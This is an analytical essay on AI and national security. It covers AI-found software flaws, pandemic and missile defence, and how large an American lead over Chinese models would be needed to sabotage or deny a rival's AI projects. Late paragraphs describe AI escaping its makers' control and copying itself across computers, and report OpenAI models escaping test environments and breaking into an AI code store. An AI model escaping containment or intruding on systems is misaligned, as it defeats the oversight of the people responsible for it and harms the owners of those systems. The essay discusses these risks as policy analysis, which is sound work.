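In November OpenAI announced that a specialised model had found 948 potential flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, reports that the company had prepared repairs, while The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites an account that the owners had already patched everything. The search cost $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw. At that price, computing costs are unlikely to be the main limit on defenders. Anthropic originally offered $100 million of free model use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which suggests that it first expected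 finding flaws to be the expensive part. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced an additional $35 million fund for open-source security in August.

Meanwhile the head start was shrinking. Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, an engineer interested in security as a hobby, used a model that OpenAI had released in July to examine some code he knew. Within two hours it had found a severe flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz had joined OpenAI's programme for defenders by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably get access the same way.

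### One opening is enough

A patch protects only the machines that install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The attackers did not have to find the flaw themselves, because the US National Security Agency had discovered it and kept it for its own use until thieves stole it. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

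An attacker can get in through a single exposed machine that the defender failed to patch. Suppose an organisation has 200 machines that outsiders can reach, and each has a 99% chance of being up to date. All 200 would be up to date only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), so an attacker would find a way in the other 87% of the time.

The defender can improve those odds without finding another flaw. If it takes 180 of the machines off the internet, the attacker's chance of finding an opening among the remaining 20 falls to about 18%. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic has begun to recommend a similar step for software, shutting off code that outsiders don't need to reach. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, put about 20% of its code out of reach of users who have not logged in. Any undiscovered flaw in that code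 is now much harder to attack, whoever has the better model.

After getting in, an intruder who wants to cut off a city's electricity must also complete many steps without anyone noticing, while the defender needs to succeed only once. In the earlier example of a 32-step attack, a small improvement in defence at each step made most attempts fail. So a lead of several months could protect a bank or cloud company that installs updates quickly and watches its network, but it would do much less for a waterworks with a 20-year-old control system.

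Repairing flaws in shared software also weakens the enforcer's ability to sabotage rivals. Linux runs data centres in both China and the United States, so when the leader reports a flaw for repair, it can no longer use that flaw to sabotage a training run. A leader could keep its best discoveries secret for attacks, as the National Security Agency did, but then its own hospitals would remain exposed to anyone else who found the same flaws.

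### Pathogens spread faster than vaccines

If a rival's model could help a small group design a pandemic virus, a ban on that model would protect people only until another developer trained a similar one. Defences would last longer, but most are slow to put in place.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, testing, making and delivering vaccines took much longer than designing them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. By the end of 2021, about half of the world's people had received a full initial course, but in the poorest countries fewer than one in ten had received any dose. Better AI could hardly have shortened the design stage. It might help to choose candidates that succeed in trials, or to run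 factories better, but people would still have to make and deliver billions of doses.

Health agencies and vaccine makers aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even this could be too slow on its own. If cases double every three days, one case becomes about 8.6 billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days. Real epidemics slow down long before that, as people catch the disease or stay at home, but a vaccine that arrived on day 100 would still miss most of the outbreak. If masks and clean indoor air stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 1,000 cases by day 100.

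Those measures work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has designed yet. They need little AI, but the stockpiles and building work take years. A government with a lead of only a few months would be too late if it waited to start until its own models could design pathogens.

### New weapons and old missiles

Physical weapons give the leader more time to respond, because a rival with a good design still has to build factories. The leader might see them going up and start on a countermeasure, and its own models may already have suggested one. Weapons that need only new software on existing hardware give it less time. In Ukraine, both sides have had to change their drones and jamming equipment every few months, and when jamming blocked radio signals, engineers guided drones through kilometres of thin optical fibre instead. China makes most of the world's commercial drones,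 so in a contest like that, an American lead in models might matter less than China's lead in production.

Missile defence is the hardest case. A leader might want it in case a rival's AI designed better missiles or the rival retaliated for sabotage. But interceptors that stop new missiles also stop old ones, including those the rival relies on to deter a nuclear attack.

Suppose the rival has 600 warheads and the leader's shield stops 90% of incoming warheads. If the rival fires everything, 60 get through, which is enough to bring down the leader's government. If the leader strikes first and destroys 95% of the warheads on the ground, 30 remain and only three get through. An imperfect shield is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first. The rival has reason to feel threatened once it sees that the leader will soon be able to carry out such a strike, even if it doesn't believe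 the leader is planning one.

American officials reached this conclusion in the 1960s. When the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin was indignant, because he thought it obvious that defending one's people was moral and attacking others was not. The Soviet government later changed its mind. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each country gave up defending its whole territory and could protect only two sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Both governments accepted that if each left its cities exposed, the other would be less likely to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis.

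The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed protection from small attacks by countries such as North Korea. Over the following years, Russia responded with weapons meant to get past any shield, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. In May 2025 President Trump announced the Golden Dome, a system that would put interceptors in orbit. China and Russia called the plan deeply destabilising. If a leader in AI built such a shield to make a rival's systems tolerable, the rival would have reason to see it as a bid for dominance and to act before it was finished. This kind of defence does not reduce the lead needed, because building it takes much of the same capability as a disarming strike.

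### Defences that threaten nobody

The objection applies only to defences that weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. Backup generators, cleaner air and patched hospital software don't make China's missiles any less useful. The leader can also give these defences away. A country that kept a vaccine for itself might look as if it were preparing to use the disease as a weapon, but a vaccine that everyone can make doesn't help an attacker.

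Even missile defence has less threatening forms. Interceptors around a missile field protect the owner's ability to retaliate but leave its cities exposed, which is why the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could permit them. Securing nuclear command networks against hackers also protects the ability to retaliate without shielding cities. A leader in AI has good reason to want its rivals to secure their networks too, because a government that trusts its warning systems is less likely to fire by mistake.

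Cyber defence is harder to classify. If the leader's laboratories were impenetrable, rivals could no longer sabotage them, which would undermine the standoff of mutual sabotage. Protecting civilian systems such as waterworks and banks does not have this effect, so the leader could secure those first and share what it learns.

Within these limits, better defences could make denial unnecessary against criminals using last year's models and against a rival state whose AI mainly makes familiar cyberattacks cheaper. They could eventually do the same for many engineered diseases, if governments pay for the stockpiles and building work in advance. Until governments have done so, a model that can guide a small team in making a pandemic virus remains a reason to stop a project, or at least to make sure its developer limits who can use the model. A rival that used AI to redesign its conventional weapons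 would be an ordinary military problem, which the leader could meet with weapons of its own.

An AI that escapes its makers' control is the clearest case where the leader would still have to stop a rival's project. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to machines. Their defences include requiring human approval for important decisions and removing AI systems that do harm. A government can impose these at home but not on its rival's ministries. If an AI escaped more suddenly and copied itself onto computers around the world, patched software and monitoring by cloud companies would slow its spread, but tracking it down would probably require a trustworthy AI that was at least as capable.

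A lead in model capability doesn't guarantee a lead in defence. The Vanguard USA reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from test environments and broke into part of a major online store of AI code. Caution wouldn't protect a defensive lead either. If the leader stopped at the strongest model it could control and a less careful rival carried on, the rival would eventually build something the leader's defences had never faced. Buterin himself came to want a fallback for such cases, and in a January 2025 essay he proposed that governments prepare a way to switch off 90–99% of the world's AI computing power for a year or two, to give defenders time to catch up.

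## How large a lead does each goal need, and how large are the leads of 2026?

If its defences aren't good enough, a leader has to stop a rival's project before the rival finishes the model. Suppose the clock starts when the leader's own models reach the level of capability that it wants to keep from the rival. A rival that is eight months behind will get there eight months later. In that time the leader has to turn its new models into working tools for espionage or cyberattack, find the project, decide what to do about it, and act. If each step has to wait for the one before,

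lead needed = time to build tools + time to find the project + time to decide + time to act

| Situation | Build tools | Find | Decide | Act | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known site, tools and plans ready | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 month |
| Tools ready, site unknown | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 months |
| No tools, site unknown | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 months |
| No tools, well-hidden site | 6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 21 months |
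| No tools, site unknown, very slow government | 6 | 3 | 39 | 1 | 49 months |

These numbers are illustrative, except for the 39 months, which is the time between Kennedy's first approach to Khrushchev about the Chinese bomb and the American decision not to attack.

Finding and deciding matter most because each can take anywhere from days to years, and a lead in model capability doesn't reliably shorten either. Better AI can search satellite images faster, but it can't make a divided cabinet agree. Building the tools depends most on AI, and a leader could cut the 12 months to nine by searching while it builds them.

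An enforcer that already has suitable tools, such as aircraft and an informant, doesn't need to be ahead in AI. It can act as soon as it notices the rival's preparations, so the time it has depends on how long the rival takes. At a site like Horinger, 20 months of construction and 145 days of training would give the enforcer about two years. But if the rival uses a data centre that is already running, there may be nothing to find until training starts. An enforcer that needs six months to find the project, decide and act would then be too late to stop a training run of less than five months, however long its lead in AI.

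### The cost of repetition

A successful attack delays the rival only for as long as it takes to rebuild. If rebuilding takes nine months, the enforcer has to find the project again, decide and act within that time. An enforcer that needs six months can keep this up, but one that needs 15 months because the rival has learned to hide will probably be too late to stop the second attempt.

Cyberattacks are harder to repeat than missile strikes. Once the rival has fixed the flaw that an attack used, the enforcer may need another six months to build a new tool, which brings the total to 12 months. For as long as the ban lasts, an enforcer that relies on cyberattacks therefore has to keep finding flaws that its rival has missed.

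Each attack also carries a risk of war. Suppose every action delays the rival by nine months and has a 5% chance of starting a major war, independently of the others. Thirteen actions would cover 117 months, or nearly ten years. The chance of getting through all of them without a major war is

0.95¹³ ≈ 51%

| Delay per action | Actions in ten years | 1% risk each | 5% risk each | 10% risk each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
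| 3 months | 40 | 67% | 13% | 1% |
| 9 months | 13 | 88% | 51% | 25% |
| 24 months | 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |

The important measure is the risk of war per month of delay. Over a decade, repeated strikes that each buy two years at a 10% risk leave slightly better odds of avoiding war than strikes that each buy nine months at a 5% risk. Even very safe sabotage becomes risky over time if each action buys little delay. For example, 120 actions that each buy a month at a 0.5% risk leave a 55% chance of avoiding war.

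The risk of war from each action would probably not stay constant. If it started at 5% and rose by one percentage point with each action, because the rival grew angrier or the enforcer had to hit harder targets, the chance of avoiding war over 13 actions would fall to about 22%. The risk could also decline if both governments came to treat sabotage as routine.

The simplest way for the enforcer to improve its odds is to need fewer years of enforcement. Three actions would provide 27 months, which might be enough time to stockpile vaccines or negotiate an agreement, with an 86% chance of avoiding a major war. Enforcement over 30 years would take 40 actions, and the chance of avoiding a major war would fall to 13%.

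### What dominance would take instead

The first step takes much longer for military dominance. Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. Adding two months to decide and one to act brings the required lead to 27 to 63 months. The leader would have to keep that lead while its rival watched it deploy satellites and interceptors.

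Denial usually needs a much smaller lead than dominance. But a government that took 39 months to decide would need a 49-month lead to stop a single project, which is well within the range of leads needed for dominance.

Dominance has the advantage that the leader might have to fight for it only once, but that one attempt has to work. By the earlier warhead calculation, an attack would almost certainly leave some weapons intact if the rival had dispersed them, so even a decade of repeated sabotage looks like the better gamble. Denial compares less favourably the longer the ban has to last.

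### A company, a small state, a regional power and a nuclear peer

The lead an enforcer needs also depends on whom it is trying to stop and who is helping. These figures come from the same calculations for four targets, and again they are only illustrations.

| Target | Enforcer | Lead needed | Delay per action | War risk per action | Ten years without a major war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company | One state | 3 months | 12 months | 0.1% | 99% |
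| Foreign company | Coalition | 2 months | 24 months | 0.1% | Over 99% |
| Small state | One state | 6 months | 12 months | 1% | 90% |
| Small state | Coalition | 7 months | 24 months | 0.5% | 98% |
| Non-nuclear regional power | One state | 9 months | 12 months | 10% | 35% |
| Non-nuclear regional power | Coalition | 10 months | 24 months | 5% | 77% |
| Nuclear peer | One state | 12 months | 9 months | 5% | 51% |
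| Nuclear peer | Coalition | 14 months | 12 months | 5% | 60% |

A company has no missiles, and a court order can close the site if the host government cooperates. The enforcer can do this without a lead in AI, even if the company has the better model. But if the host government refuses, the enforcer has to deal with a state.

A coalition usually needs slightly more time because more governments have to agree. But each action can cause a longer delay, since a target that can't make advanced chips would struggle to replace them if every supplier joined. One large supplier outside the coalition could undo most of this added delay. A coalition may even be quicker against a company, because its members' police and regulators can act directly.

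War is more likely with a regional power than with a nuclear peer because an enforcer that doesn't fear nuclear retaliation is more likely to choose war. The 10% estimate may be too low, since a much larger war followed within a year of the 2025 bombing of Iran. But the enforcer can expect to survive such a war, so its leaders might accept a risk that would be reckless against China.

Allies help least against a nuclear peer. They can contribute spies, bases and control over chipmaking machinery, but the peer keeps its nuclear arsenal, and some allies will be within easy range of its conventional missiles.

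### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements in 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the strongest models that anyone can download, which are currently Chinese, against the strongest closed ones. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one of these Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* compares the hacking ability of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with that of earlier closed models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives an overall figure based on dozens of tests.

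| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, overall | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, overall | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, five fields | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, overall | Late 2026 | 6½ months |

The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. DeepSeek's model matched American models released about two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it performed about as well as one released eight months earlier. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI settled on its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers were unlikely to have trained on. However, CAISI is part of one of the governments in the race.

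In CAISI's method, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 for ability and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The gap between the two models was small in mathematics and large in programming and hacking. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%.

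AISI found a four-month lag on 70 short hacking tasks, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released in February. The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got no further than a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on.

Public estimates of the lead can change much faster than the models do. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was typical of the reaction. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the test "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit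 a flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in about 20.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an October estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence that the gap in benchmark scores had shrunk to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% comes from a DeepSeek score of 81.1 and an Anthropic score of 83.4. If many of a test's questions are easy for both models, their scores can be close even when one model is far better at the hard questions. A 3% gap also doesn't translate into a number of months.

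By late November the estimates were moving the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find it harder to distil American models. On one widely used index, the leading American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47, though a recent change in the index's method had slightly hurt Chinese models.

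### The lead in compute is much larger

According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which gives the United States a sevenfold advantage. Other counts differ because they measure different things. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading chips' computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 times.

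An advantage of that size should produce a lead in models longer than six or seven months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an IFP analysis in which 16 times the training compute would give a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese companies recover roughly half of that by distilling American models. This account is second-hand, but the 13 months is plausible. If training runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a 16-fold advantage is worth about 12 months.

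The compute lead may also last longer. Epoch AI expects Nvidia in 2028 to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives its forecast of a roughly hundredfold gap in output. But American policy could shrink the lead sooner. CFR calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

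Washington has moved in the opposite direction. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. As ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models.

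If the rule added six months, the American lead would grow to about 12 months, enough for the enforcer in the first table that starts without tools and doesn't know the site. But ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which also doesn't yet cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. Any effect on the gap between models would be delayed, because Chinese companies can still release models they trained before the rule.

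### Why the gap between models isn't a gap in enforcement

A lead of six and a half months would be just enough for an enforcer that had its tools ready and needed six months for the rest. But the measurements compare released models, whereas a government would want to know what each side could do to the other's data centres.

A security service may have models that the public can't test. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release, and Chinese companies also keep some models closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 4. The gap between the two governments' best models could therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between public ones.

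A follower can also commit sabotage without the world's best hacking model if the target is slow to update its software. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind on hacking, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

The follower's models may also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was much less capable, but an attacker could try about 70 times with it for the cost of one attempt with a closed model. This would help less against a defended network, since repeated failures would set off alarms.

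Many of the means of enforcement, such as drones, informants and control over chip supplies, have little to do with models, and a comparison of test scores does not measure them. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in the chip supply as the United States.

The lead in compute helps an enforcer more directly, because it affects how long each attack delays the rival. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's Horinger site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. A country with few sites of that size would find it hard to replace one. In the earlier example, if scarce chips stretched the delay from nine months to 24 months, the chance of a decade without a major war would rise from 51% to 77%, even if the gap between models stayed the same.

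### Would a larger lead calm the rival or provoke it?

One view is that a longer lead gives a country more leverage. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts. A country with a two-year lead would have time to pause, tighten its security and offer its rival a deal. 80,000 Hours points out that Chinese companies depend on American technology to keep up, which suggests that Washington could slow AI development in both countries.

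The opposing view is that a growing lead gives a rival government that expects to be weaker next year a reason to act this year, while sabotage might still work.

Both views can be right about the same rival. Suppose the rival values its independence at 100 units, and attacking the leader's AI projects has a 50% chance of preserving it but would bring retaliation that does 20 units of harm. The attack is worth 50 − 20 = 30. The leader also offers a deal that limits both sides' projects, and the rival values that deal at 40.

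If the rival sees only a 30% chance that the leader will come to dominate it, waiting is worth 70, so it turns down the deal and doesn't attack. If a larger lead raises that chance to 80%, waiting is worth only 20. This gives the leader leverage, because the rival now prefers the deal to waiting, but it also means the rival attacks if there is no deal.

The outcome then depends on whether the rival trusts the leader. If the rival sees only a 60% chance that the leader will keep its word, and expects to get nothing from a broken deal, the deal is worth 24 to it and attacking looks better again. A leader that grows much stronger after signing has less reason to keep its word, so the lead that makes its offer attractive can also make the rival doubt it.

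Recent events don't settle the question. In *The chip war's next battleground*, Miller reports that the United States and China ended their November summit in Shenzhen without extending their trade truce, which expires in January. Washington had restricted rented chips shortly before the summit. But Miller says both countries had been preparing for another test of strength before November, so the restrictions may not be why the truce wasn't extended. According to ChinaTalk, Xi Jinping might not mind the restrictions, which would fit with Beijing's own limits on buying American chips.

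In the example, a rival facing a 60% to 70% chance of domination would accept a deal it trusted but wouldn't attack without one. A leader that wanted leverage without the danger of an attack would have to make its offer within that range. Commentators declared the American lead erased in July 2026 and by November were predicting a nine-month lead, so neither government could easily tell when the range had begun or ended.
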